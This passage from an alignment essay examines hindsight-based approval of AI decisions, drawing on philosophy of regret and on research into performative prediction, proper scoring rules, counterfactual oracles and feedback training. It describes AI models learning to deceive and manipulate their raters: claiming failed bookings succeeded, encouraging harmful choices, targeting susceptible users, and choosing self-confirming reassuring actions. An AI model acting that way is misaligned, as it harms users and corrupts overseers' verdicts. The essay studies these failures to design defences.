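Wallace developed his account partly in response to Bernard Williams, who discussed a painter loosely based on Gauguin. The painter abandons his family to work in the South Seas and succeeds as an artist. Williams held that the painter can't fundamentally regret leaving, since his later life depends on it, and that this justifies the decision after the fact. Wallace thinks Williams is wrong, at least about justification. Suppose a friend breaks his promise to drive you to the airport, so you miss your flight, and the plane crashes.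 You can't regret that he broke his promise, but he should still have kept it.

The hindsight proposal therefore has a possible defence, because it asks people which action was best rather than whether they are glad of what they did. The young mother could truthfully answer that she should have waited, although she is glad she didn't. If judges kept these two questions apart, attachment would not distort their verdicts. But Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, warns that parents who compare their lives with the childless lives they might have had may only be reporting that they are glad to have their children. She suggests asking people for their reasons, which can show whether this has happened. That isn't possible when a model learns from ordinary writing, and people who call a decision the best they ever made rarely explain whether they mean that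 it was the best choice or that they are glad they made it.

### When the choice shapes the judge

Attachment is only one way a choice can affect the person who later judges it. In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used this story in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* to discuss *adaptive preferences*, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get. A worker who can't leave a bad job may come to think he never wanted a better one.

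People looking back on a choice often can no longer take the option they rejected, which may lead them to think less of it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research which found that people often come to value what they chose more and what they rejected less, especially when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. So a person's approval of a close decision may result partly from having made it. This does little harm if the preferences were weak because the options were about equally good, but if they were weak because the person knew little about the options, the approval could hide a serious mistake.

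It can be hard to say whether a preference is adaptive. Many deaf adults are glad that nobody cured their deafness when they were babies. Some critics see this as sour grapes, a view the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has criticised. Harman also thinks these adults' preference is reasonable, because deafness has shaped who they are. But she denies that it shows what parents should choose for a deaf baby, because deafness has not yet shaped the baby in this way. She believes parents should choose treatment, which she acknowledges is controversial, but her objection to the inference doesn't depend on that belief.

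The philosopher L. A. Paul describes *transformative experiences*, which can teach people something they could not have learned any other way and can change what they care about. As Harman restates Paul's argument about parenthood, a woman can't know what it is like to be a parent until she becomes one, just as someone who has never seen colour can't know what it is like to see red. She therefore can't know how valuable parenthood would be for her, and can't choose rationally by imagining what it would be like.

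Harman disputes both steps. Before she had a child, she had seen a close friend raise a baby and had loved that baby herself, so parenthood felt much as she expected. She also argues that people can learn the value of an experience they can't imagine. If everyone who opened a mysterious box said that it gave them an amazing new experience, and they all seemed to lead more fulfilling lives afterwards, it would be rational to open the box. An AI that had learned from thousands of such reports could give useful advice on such choices.

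Reports are less helpful when the experience changes people's values, because everyone who can give one has already changed. In another of Harman's examples, she considers joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. She likes her tendency to challenge authority and doesn't mind being a little lazy. If she joined, she would become tougher and more respectful, and she would value those traits. With some invented ratings out of 10, her choice might look like this:

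| Choice | Rated by the person she becomes if she stays out | Rated by the person she becomes if she joins |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 7 | 4 |
| Join | 5 | 8 |

Each of these people prefers the life she has. An AI that predicts the verdict after each choice compares the 7 with the soldier's 8, so it recommends joining. But the ratings come from people with different values, and there may be no common scale. The AI's advice would also depend on how generously soldiers rate. If the soldier rated everything two points lower, she would still prefer joining by the same amount, but the AI would compare 7 with 6 and recommend staying out.

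### If a person's good is what they would want

All this assumes that a choice can be good or bad independently of what people want, which many philosophers deny. Heathwood's *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare* describes a similar dispute about reasons for action. Some philosophers think that only a person's desires provide reasons to act, others think that only objective facts about value do, and a third group accepts both sources.

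Harman notes that if well-being consists of satisfied desires, a person's later satisfaction can be part of what makes a choice good. Her own view depends only on the weaker claim that gladness can be a sign of a good choice.

Most people accept that someone can want what is bad for them, since wants can rest on mistakes. On *ideal-adviser theories*, what is good for a person therefore depends on what a better-informed version of them would want. Peter Railton set out an influential theory of this kind in 1986. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A version of Lonnie who fully understood his body and circumstances and made no errors of reasoning would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so on this theory clear fluids are good for him.

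On such a theory, a hindsight verdict can be wrong only to the extent that the actual judge differs from the ideal one. Let W(a) be how good action a is, a* the best action, a_I the ideal adviser's choice and a_J the actual judge's choice. The loss from following the actual judge is:

W(a*) − W(a_J) = [W(a*) − W(a_I)] + [W(a_I) − W(a_J)]

If the ideal adviser's attitudes determine what is good, the first difference is zero by definition. The second shrinks as the judge's choices get closer to the ideal adviser's. This is the strongest argument for the 2026 forum post's claim that the gap is small. Developers could try to reduce the gap by giving judges better information and more time.

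If value doesn't depend on attitudes, the first difference may never disappear. Suppose a farmer knows everything about what his hens feel, reasons perfectly, and still doesn't care. If their suffering is bad regardless of what he wants, a perfect prediction of his informed verdict will still lead to a bad choice. Railton would not have treated the farmer's wants as decisive either, because his theory of a person's good concerns only that person, and on moral questions he counted the interests of everyone affected equally.

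The young mother's case doesn't refute ideal-adviser theories. She knows the facts, but she judges from within one of the two lives and loves someone who exists only in that life. An adviser who fully understood both lives, and wasn't yet attached to anyone in either, could want the fourteen-year-old to wait. But the theory then gives no special authority to the mother's later approval. It relies on a judge who has hindsight without having lived through the choice, and no such person exists.

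David Sobel argued in 1994 that such an adviser may be impossible. To compare lives, she would have to know what each is like from the inside, and knowing one life can make it impossible to experience another as it really is. Someone who has lived in ten countries can't experience what it is like to have known only one village. Sobel doubted that she could compare the lives fairly even if she lived each in turn, with her memory wiped in between, and recalled them all at the end. He also suggested that she might regard an ordinary life as we would regard life after severe brain damage, and conclude that the ordinary person would be better off dead.

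In 1995, Connie Rosati raised a related objection about authority. People differ in what they can appreciate, partly because of their characters. To appreciate everything about every life she might lead, a person might have to change so much that what she then wanted would no longer show what was good for her before the change. A shy woman, for example, could reasonably ask why she should follow the wishes of someone who began as her but now has a different character.

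Railton's theory partly answers the worry about contempt for ordinary lives, because what counts is what the adviser would want if she were about to take the actual person's place. She may want more sophisticated pleasures for herself and still recognise that they would be wasted on the traveller. Another reply is that most decisions don't require complete information. Lonnie needs to know that he is dehydrated, but he doesn't need to have lived every possible life. This reply works well for choices about drinks and valves, but much less well for the choice between parenthood and childlessness, where the hardest thing to know is what each life is like.

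The adviser could also learn about lives she hasn't led by asking the people who lead them, as Harman recommends for parenthood. But an ideal-adviser theory can't rely on this as heavily as Harman can. If what is good for a woman depends on her own informed reactions, other people's reports can only help to predict those reactions, not establish what they should be.

### Idealised judges in proposals for AI

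Two well-known proposals for AI also appeal to what people would want under better conditions. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed *coherent extrapolated volition*, in which an AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and act where those wishes agreed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the broader term *indirect normativity* for describing how to find out what is good instead of listing good things.

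Christiano's essay on Arbital calls approval-direction closely related to Bostrom's indirect normativity, but more practical. To judge final outcomes directly, people would have to define an overseer able to evaluate the entire future of the universe, while an approval-directed agent needs only an ordinary overseer at first. Christiano expects gradual improvements to that overseer to lead eventually to the judge that indirect normativity describes, provided that each overseer recognises real improvements and approves of them.

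Christiano also worries that an overseer who reflects for a very long time might come to care less about the real world or become convinced that he is living in a simulation. This is a practical form of Rosati's objection, because the final verdict might come from someone whose priorities the original person doesn't share. Christiano thinks the problem is much less severe if the overseer has only a few hours, as in his recipe for a question-answering system, because the overseer's values and beliefs shouldn't change much in that time.

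A few hours of reflection is enough for someone to notice that a bridge is risky, but probably not to overcome a prejudice that everyone around them shares. Developers who allow more time for reflection can correct more mistakes, but they also make it harder to tell whether a new conclusion corrects a mistake or reflects a change of priorities. People who judge a decision decades later have had plenty of time to think, but they have also grown older and formed new attachments, so their values may have changed for reasons unrelated to the decision.

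### Whose verdict counts

The hindsight proposal relies on what "people" will say was best, but people often disagree even when they know the same facts. Suppose an AI advises a company to move its factory abroad. A year later, the owners say this was the best decision, and the workers who lost their jobs say it wasn't. More information may not resolve the disagreement, because each group is judging by its own interests. If the AI predicts only the verdict of its operator, in this case the owners, the workers' interests will affect its advice only as much as the owners care about them.

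As the London Review of Books explains, Wallace thinks Gauguin should feel deeply ambivalent about leaving his family. He has a reason to affirm his choice, but his success does nothing to weaken his family's complaint. In the young mother's case, by contrast, the daughter could complain that she deserved a mother who was ready to look after her, but she also prefers having been born to never having lived.

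The same difficulty affects later generations. Suppose a government lets an AI choose between two energy plans. Each plan leads to different jobs in different towns, so different couples meet and have different children. After two centuries, almost nobody alive under one plan would have existed under the other. If the chosen plan pollutes the country but leaves people with lives they are glad to have, by Wallace's reasoning they can't wholly regret it. If the AI judges the plans only by whether people will later be glad of them, either plan could pass.

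Wallace even accepts that if someone's ancestors met in a refugee camp during a pointless war, unconditional love for that person commits us to affirming the war. Nagel rejects this and suggests that affirmation has something like a statute of limitations, so people can treat the distant past as a given. On that view, the people living under the polluting plan could be glad to exist without approving of the plan. They could then compare the plans on their merits, if someone asked them to.

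### When the judge should answer

Even a single person may give different verdicts at different times. Christiano wrote that an overseer's values are stable even though the overseer is not. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested how stable moral judgements are over a few days. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children and the number of past violent crimes.

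Each session contained 60 comparisons. Six of them appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and features shuffled so that participants wouldn't recognise the repeats. Participants took part in up to five sessions, up to three days apart, and the analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

On average, people gave their less common answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less so when the features conflicted. Suppose someone gives her less common answer 20% of the time, independently on each occasion. Two of her answers to the same question will then disagree 32% of the time. An AI that knew her habits perfectly, but not how she would feel on the day, could predict her answer correctly at most 80% of the time.

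The patients were imaginary, so nobody learned between sessions what happened to them, and hindsight did not cause these changes. If a person approves of a decision beforehand and condemns it a year later, part of the difference may be the same kind of variation.

Keswani and colleagues also built a simple statistical model of each person's answers in each session. A person's models agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12). The researchers then trained AI systems to predict individual answers. One type of personal model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were least consistent on both measures than for the 147 who were most consistent. In three of four tests on the less consistent group, the predictions got worse as people answered more questions after the training session.

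Some of these changes may have been improvements. People who came to rely on fewer features may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may just have been tired. Keswani and colleagues found that the choices alone could not show which explanation was right, and recommend asking people for their reasons. The right response depends on why the choices changed. If the changes are random, asking the person from the earlier example five times and taking the majority answer would reduce her error rate from 20% to about 6%. But if she has changed her mind after careful thought, the majority may still reflect the view she has given up.

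The study covered only two weeks and asked members of the public about imaginary patients. Doctors making real decisions might be more consistent. But people's views may change more over decades than over days, and a hindsight verdict could come decades after the decision.

Kanwal and Tran propose a formal rule that makes the date explicit. Let τ be everything that happens up to time T, including how the person's preferences change, and let θ_T be those preferences at T. D_refl(τ; θ_T) measures how dissatisfied the person is at T with the way things went. It is high if she would then prefer some readily available alternative. Their condition, which they call *reflective endorsement*, is:

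D_refl(τ; θ_T) < ε_refl

Here ε_refl is the most dissatisfaction the designers will allow. Suppose they set it at 0.2, and a student's dissatisfaction with a very demanding course is 0.6 after a month, 0.1 after ten years and 0.4 after forty. An AI that recommended the course would satisfy the condition only at ten years. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the result depends on T, and mention the alternative of requiring endorsement over a period of time. They leave open how to measure dissatisfaction and which parts of the past should count as open to revision.

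This is one of five conditions they propose, and it would not be enough by itself. The young mother would meet it at any date after her child's birth, because she would never prefer an alternative in which the child didn't exist.

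## Choices that change the verdict passed on them

The young mother approves of her choice partly because she made it. An AI that acts on predicted verdicts can face many decisions like hers, in which the judge will approve of whatever the AI does.

Suppose a company suspects that somebody has broken into its network, and lets an AI decide how to respond. Action X is a thorough investigation that will find the intruder and stop the theft of customer records. Action Y is a cheap inspection that will find nothing and produce a reassuring certificate. After X, the company's director will see evidence of the break-in, and there is a 90% chance she will say that X was best and a 10% chance she will say that Y would have been enough. After Y, she will see only the certificate, and there is a 99% chance she will say that Y was best.

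If the AI predicts that the director will favour X and therefore does X, its prediction will probably be correct, and the same is true of Y. Because both predictions are self-confirming, an AI could choose the inspection every time and predict her verdicts very accurately. The resulting loss is part of the third difference in the gap, V(a2) − V(a3).

### Choosing between two predictions that both come true

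The 2026 forum post discusses a similar case and distinguishes two kinds of model. The first has no aims regarding the world and returns the verdict to which it assigns the highest probability. The second estimates how likely each possible answer would be to be correct if the model gave it, then gives the answer with the highest estimate. The second kind always chooses Y here, because 99% is more than 90%.

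What the first kind does depends on what it expects itself to do. Let p be the probability it assigns to choosing Y. The probability that the director will favour Y is then:

P(verdict for Y) = 0.1(1 − p) + 0.99p = 0.1 + 0.89p

| Probability the model gives to choosing Y (p) | Probability of a verdict for Y | Most probable verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | X |
| 0.5 | 54.5% | Y |
| 1 | 99% | Y |

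A model will choose whichever of X and Y it predicts it will choose. The tipping point is at p = 0.45.

According to the post, the two kinds of model become equivalent if the model gives every output the same probability in advance, because the probability of each verdict then equals its probability conditional on the matching output. That explanation isn't quite right, since the table gives 54.5% for Y at p = 0.5, not 99%. Both kinds of model do make the same choice when there are two equally likely actions, but they may not when there are three or more, because the verdict for an action also gains probability from cases in which the AI does something else and the judge wishes it had taken that action.

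The post considers it unlikely that a well-trained model would have no view at all, but a view in favour of X is not always enough. Suppose the investigation is so disruptive that the director would approve of it only 40% of the time. A verdict for Y is then more likely even if the model is certain that it will choose X, so X is no longer a stable choice. The model therefore passes over a good but unpopular action for a bad one that creates its own support, even though it has no wish to influence anyone.

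### The card test

The forum post proposes a test to find out which kind of model a training method produces. A questioner with a standard deck of cards tells the model that he will put the queen of hearts on the table if it answers "yes" and a random card if it answers "no". He then asks whether the card will be a heart. According to the post, a model that tries to make its answers correct will answer "yes", and a model that only predicts will answer "no".

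"No" is right 75% of the time, not 25% as the post says, because 25% is the chance that a random card is a heart. "Yes" is still the safer answer, because it is always right. But "no" is also reasonable for a model that predicts it will say "no".

The bigger problem is that "yes" is just as stable. If the model predicts that it will answer "yes", it should also predict a heart, which makes "yes" the answer it should give. If it gives probability q to answering "yes", the chance of a heart is 0.25 + 0.75q, which is above 50% whenever q is above one third. A model with no prior view of its answer would set q at 50%, put the chance of a heart at 62.5%, and answer "yes". So a "yes" does not by itself prove that the model aims to influence the world.

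Changing the odds doesn't help. Suppose answering "yes" is more likely to turn out right than answering "no", so a model that tries to make itself correct answers "yes". If "yes" would be right more than half the time, a model that only predicts will also answer "yes" if it expects to. If "yes" would be right less than half the time, so would "no", and the model that only predicts has no stable answer, because expecting to give either answer makes the other more likely to be right.

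A "no" is more informative, because a model that accepted what the questioner said and aimed only to be correct would not give that answer. But the model may have answered "no" just because that is the answer to most questions about random cards and hearts. In that case, its answer is little evidence of what it would do with a network, a director and a certificate.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

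*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general theory of such situations. The paper calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. In its example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

They distinguish two senses in which a predictor could be good. Let θ be a model's settings, D(θ) the data that result from using the model with those settings, and ℓ the error on each case.

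- A model θ_S is *performatively stable* if no other settings would have had a lower average error on D(θ_S), the data that its own use produced.
- A model θ_O is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest average error when each candidate is measured on the data that its own use would produce.

The stable point θ_S minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] with Z drawn from D(θ_S), and the optimal point θ_O minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] with Z drawn from D(θ). In the network case, always choosing X and always choosing Y are both stable. Only Y is optimal, because it leads to a wrong prediction 1% of the time, compared with 10% for X.

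*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor as one whose optimality "cannot be refuted on the basis of the data that it induces". The company could therefore study years of accurate verdicts about cheap inspections without learning that anything was wrong. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out that stable models can be far from optimal, and develop methods for finding the optimum directly. This may be sensible for a bank that wants fewer losses, but if the quantity being minimised is the error in predicting a director's verdict, these methods would push the AI towards Y.

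A coin-tossing example from Perdomo and colleagues suggests a better test than the cards. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability of heads, and the true probability then becomes 60% plus a fifth of the announced figure. The only stable forecast is 75%, because 60% plus a fifth of 75% is 75%. But a forecaster that wants the smallest expected squared error should announce 83.3%. The true probability is then only 76.7%, so the forecast is too high, but the coin is more predictable and the expected squared error falls from 0.188 to 0.183. If a model believed the setup and could do the arithmetic, an answer of 75% would mean it was predicting, and an answer of 83.3% would mean it was using its influence over the coin.

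### Why good scoring does not bring honest forecasts

A *proper scoring rule* scores forecasts so that forecasters expect the best score if they report what they really believe. It works as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy made this assumption explicit in a 1956 paper.

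Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, examine what happens without that assumption. In one example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces probability p, the true probability becomes:

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

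Three forecasts of a bank run, 10%, 60% and 90%, are accurate once people have read them. Under the common quadratic scoring rule, 10% and 90% both earn an expected score of 0.82, so the AI has no scoring reason to prefer 10%, even though that forecast makes a run much less likely. The AI can score even higher by announcing that a run is certain, which raises the true probability to 94.6% and the expected score to 0.892.

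Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never the honest one. If a question has two possible outcomes and the forecast has limited influence, they can design scoring rules that keep the dishonesty as small as anyone likes. But these rules must reward accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more possible outcomes, as when a judge chooses among three suppliers, no proper scoring rule can keep the dishonesty that small in every case of limited influence.

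They also simulated 948 randomly generated cases with five outcomes each. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, about what you get by shifting seven percentage points from one outcome to another. These were simple linear cases, so the figure can't be used to estimate how large the error would be for a real judge. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) likewise found that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, but he also constructed a simple class of rules that discourages this in a model with audits.

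Oesterheld and colleagues suggest another solution. If training treats the outcome as fixed while it adjusts the forecast, and repeats this as new outcomes come in, it can settle on an accurate forecast without rewarding influence. Ordinary supervised training works like this on each batch of data. This supports the forum post's argument that such training changes the model to fit the answers and has no mechanism for changing the world to fit the model. The post also argues that a goal-directed model is as unlikely to appear by accident as a program that finds the shortest path through a graph.

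That comparison is weak, because developers keep the models that predict well rather than picking at random. If they try ten versions in real use and keep the most accurate, they may select the one that makes the director easiest to predict. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* is also less optimistic than the post. It describes a predictor blind to all effects of its predictions as ideal for safety, but unlikely to arise by default.

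Even a predictor with no aims may settle on the wrong forecast. In the scheme Oesterheld and colleagues describe, whether it does depends on its starting forecast. A bank forecaster that starts just below 60% will drift down to 10%, and one that starts just above will drift up to 90%.

The forum post's plan to add later verdicts to the training data could have a similar effect, even if the AI never tries to persuade anyone. Suppose the network AI gives each answer with the probability it assigns to that answer being right, rather than always giving the most probable one. It starts by always choosing the investigation, and 10% of the resulting verdicts favour the inspection. After retraining on these verdicts, it chooses the inspection 10% of the time, and 18.9% of the next verdicts favour it. After ten rounds it chooses the inspection 63% of the time, and it eventually settles at 91%.

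Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining quickly settles close to the optimum if small changes to the model have only small effects on the data and the error measure is well behaved. Being near the optimum is reassuring for a bank setting interest rates, but not for the network AI, because its optimum is the inspection.

### Models that learned to work on their users

So far, the bad actions have been given in advance. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a language model would discover some for itself. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already had safety training. It talked to simulated users, most of them played by another copy of the same model, who rated its replies good or bad. The researchers trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations, let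 the new version talk to users, and repeated the process.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not hearing about the error | To claim the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of travelling |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A good experience after going ahead | To leave out the risks |
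| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and got more extreme as training continued. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

The advice setting is the closest to a hindsight verdict. In one example, a user who was unsure whether to take up smoking rated the chatbot after acting on its advice. Users who went ahead enjoyed it and gave higher ratings, so the model learned to persuade users to go ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that this setup is unrealistic, but it shows how a rating given after the user has acted can still come too early.

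In another version of the therapy experiment, only some of the users had this weakness, and the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when just 2% were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This makes the problem hard to notice, because a developer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the change either.

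Two remedies had limited success. Mixing in conventional safety data did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data, though it improved the model's test scores. Having another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying, but the model then learned to steer people away from booking at all, which was harder for the filter to detect.

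The experiment shows that actions like Y exist in ordinary conversations and that a fairly simple search can find them. It doesn't show that the model proposed in the forum post would manipulate people, because that model would predict verdicts without any reward, whereas the experiment rewarded its models for good ratings. The experiment also had no real users, and its models were much weaker than the strongest ones of 2026.

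### Whose preferences count when the AI can change them

In the network case, the inspection misinforms the director but does not change her values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers an AI that can also change what people want. In its example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about health will satisfy her more in the end than constantly encouraging her, so it soothes them. Alice ends up eating badly and truly satisfied, an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the request.

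To study such cases, they extend a standard model of decision-making so that the person's state of mind, θ, changes along with the world. R_θ is the reward that someone in state θ assigns to each step. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100, but they turn him into a believer, who rates it at 100. Suppose the AI shows them to him ten times in a row:

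| Who rates the ten steps | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at first | 10 × (−100) | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 9 × 100 | 800 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 10 × 100 | 1,000 |

A hindsight verdict is based on Bob's final preferences, so it rewards an AI for turning him into a person who will approve of what it has done. This can earn the AI a higher score than doing anything he originally wanted. Bob may have all the facts right when he gives his verdict, so better records would not expose the problem.

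Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences an AI should satisfy. Each either allows undesirable influence or is so cautious that the AI would often do nothing. They also note that the same numbers could describe a welcome change, such as a student coming to love a subject she once hated, so we can't tell from the mathematics alone whether the change in Bob is legitimate.

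### Asking today's judge

One defence, which alignment researchers have discussed since at least 2018, is to have the AI rate each plan by what the judge would say about it now. If someone told the director now that the inspection would miss the intruder and leave her reassured, she would reject it. Her future satisfaction doesn't count in the plan's favour, so the AI has no reason to arrange it. A 2026 restatement compares this to pride. Someone who is proud of being honest and admires a friend who values honesty won't trick that friend into thinking well of them, because they can already imagine what the friend would think of the trick.

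This works only if the AI describes its plans truthfully and completely. If it searches through millions of descriptions for the one that today's director rates highest, it may find one that misleads her. It could similarly exploit the errors of a model trained to imitate her.

The main drawback is that someone judging now can't use later knowledge. Suppose the director believes that her network is secure, and only evidence of a break-in would change her mind. Today she would choose the inspection. After a thorough investigation, she would say that investigating was best, and she would be right. The AI can tell her that it expects to find an intruder, but she has to decide whether to believe it before she can see the evidence.

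Today's judge may also be under a bad influence already. Carroll and colleagues point out that if Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the developers record his preferences, an AI that serves those preferences will keep him one. In another of their examples, a therapy chatbot trained on a patient's initial preferences keeps encouraging unhealthy ways of thinking that he would otherwise have come to question.

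As a compromise, the judge could say in advance what is allowed to change her mind. The purchasing manager could accept delivery records and independent tests but rule out gifts, glossy reports and anything the AI wrote about its own performance. The AI would then predict the verdict she would give from the permitted sources alone. This keeps some of the benefit of hindsight, but it stops only the kinds of influence she thought of.

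### Learning from answers nobody saw

A different defence breaks the link between the AI's answer and the outcome during training. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call their version a *counterfactual oracle*, where an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. It works as follows:

1. The AI gives its answer, and a random process decides whether people will see it.
2. Usually they do. The system then shuts the AI down before anyone reads the answer, and gives it a reward of zero.
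3. Occasionally they don't. An automated system keeps the answer hidden, waits to see what happens, and rewards the AI for accuracy.

The AI receives a reward only when nobody has read its answer, so it gains nothing by making the answer persuasive. Its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody read the answer. Developers could also use this approach without rewards, by training an ordinary predictor only on cases where its output stayed hidden.

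In an experiment by Armstrong and O'Rourke, a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When a prediction was made public, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would otherwise have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a public prediction of 6, and the only accurate public prediction would have been 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for public ones. The design is safe because the AI ignores its own influence, but this also means its forecasts can be wrong once people act on them.

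With hindsight verdicts, somebody else has to decide what to do about the network when the AI's answer stays hidden. If the director decides, she may choose the cheap inspection herself and be just as convinced by the certificate. If she would choose it without help a fraction h of the time, she will later favour it in a fraction 0.1 + 0.89h of hidden cases. This is the earlier formula with her habits in place of the model's predictions. If h is one half, the AI will learn to recommend the inspection.

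The design does stop the AI from finding new ways to mislead her, since actions that nobody takes in the hidden cases can't win her approval. To stop it from copying actions that she misleads herself with, the company would have to order a thorough investigation in every hidden case. Armstrong and O'Rourke make a similar point about medicine, where asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if doctors test the treatment when the answer stays hidden.

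If the company hides 1% of the AI's answers, 1,000 decisions provide only ten verdicts to learn from, and the company has to make those ten decisions without the AI's help. It also has to choose those cases at random, because if it hides answers only when little is at stake, the AI learns little about important decisions.

The design can fail when several AIs are in use. Suppose two of them advise on the same question and the company independently hides each one's answers 1% of the time. In 99% of the cases from which the first AI learns, people are still reading the second AI's answers, so the first may learn to predict a world that the second is manipulating, and vice versa. Hiding all the answers at the same time would avoid this, but different companies would have to coordinate. For the same reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting a question to a second oracle after hiding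 the first one's answer. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* agrees that counterfactual oracles can be much safer than ordinary ones, but adds that the versions people know how to build are less safe than some they don't know how to build.

Not every question needs this protection. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider it safer to ask an AI openly when the best answer would be the same whether or not the AI answered. The worst questions are those where an unlikely answer becomes likely just because the AI gives it. For choosing which research project to fund, they suggest funding both the AI's choice and a randomly picked project, then rewarding the AI for how much better its choice does. This lets the judge compare the AI's choice with a real alternative, but the funder has to pay for a second project.

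### Training on examples of honest choices

The forum post's own remedy is to add training examples in which the AI faces a self-confirming choice and takes the good action. In one, the AI plays a text game that it can win fairly or by exploiting a bug, and it is instructed not to exploit the bug. The developers tell it that if it wins, they will label whatever it did as the best action and train it on that. They then add examples of fair play to the training data. According to the post, if the examples are varied enough, the AI should learn to follow the operator's values whenever it faces a self-confirming choice.

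In the network case, such examples lower p, the probability the model gives to choosing Y. Once p is below 0.45, the investigation becomes the most probable verdict and the model chooses it. This remedy takes little effort and doesn't sacrifice hindsight. But it leaves the inspection as self-confirming as before, so a later change in the model's expectations could reverse the choice. It also can't help when the good action is so unpopular that the judge would probably condemn it.

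The developers also need to know which action is honest. This is easy with a bug they put into the game themselves, but they can't write examples about forms of manipulation they don't recognise. The post calls it a legitimate problem that a few hand-made examples might not carry over to every situation, though it says a good enough learning algorithm should pick up the general rule.

The post also proposes training on later verdicts, but these are less reliable, because a director who has accepted the certificate will produce a training example that favours cheap inspections. It therefore proposes that a jury of earlier versions of the AI, possibly with a human member, check every example and reject it unless all or nearly all of the jurors agree that it is safe.

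A jury helps if its members make different mistakes. If five jurors each independently approve one bad example in five, all five will approve only about one in 3,000. But earlier versions of a model share most of their training data, and the human member may be the person who was misled. If they all find the certificate convincing, adding more jurors won't help.

Outsiders can also exploit Christiano's version of the agent. In his essay on Arbital, Christiano writes that Arthur, when learning from examples, doesn't try to manipulate Hugh's later judgements, but he also describes how somebody else might enter ratings in Hugh's place. Suppose Arthur guards the room where Hugh enters them. Arthur expects a thief to get in and give top marks for unlocking the door, so it unlocks the door, and the thief does just that. If Arthur had expected the door to stay locked, it would have kept it locked,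 and the thief could not have rated anything. Training examples about text games might not prepare Arthur for this, but restricting who can enter ratings would protect against it.

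## Predicting verdicts, searching for high ratings, and training on ratings

Whether an AI ever finds an action like the reassuring inspection depends on how its developers turn people's judgements into behaviour. There are three main ways to do this.

| Method | What developers need | What the system does | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Text and answers written by people | Names the action people will probably call best, and carries it out | It has learned to predict something other than the intended verdict |
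| Search | A model that predicts the rating of any action | Scores many actions and takes the one with the highest score | It picks an action whose score is too high by mistake |
| Training on ratings | Ratings of the system's own behaviour | Repeats the kinds of behaviour that earned high ratings | It learns to impress the judge without doing better work |

The 2026 forum post proposes predicting the judge's verdicts. Christiano's recipe of getting a score for every available action and taking the action with the highest score is a search, and RLHF trains on ratings. A predictor mostly repeats the judge's mistakes. A search is worse because it finds the actions she overrates most, and training on her ratings can teach a system to cause mistakes she would not otherwise have made.

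### Whether a predictor can have goals

The forum post argues for prediction on the grounds that supervised training should produce a model with no goals of its own, because so few programs pursue goals. Its author is intuitively less confident than this argument suggests, and puts the chance of a goal-directed model at small or very small, but not extremely small.

Training doesn't pick programs at random, so the danger depends on what fraction of the programs that fit the training data pursue goals. Suppose one program in a million pursues goals, but such programs are a million times as likely as the others to fit the data. Then about half of the programs that fit would pursue goals. Nobody knows the real fraction, so we can't tell from this argument whether the danger is large or small.

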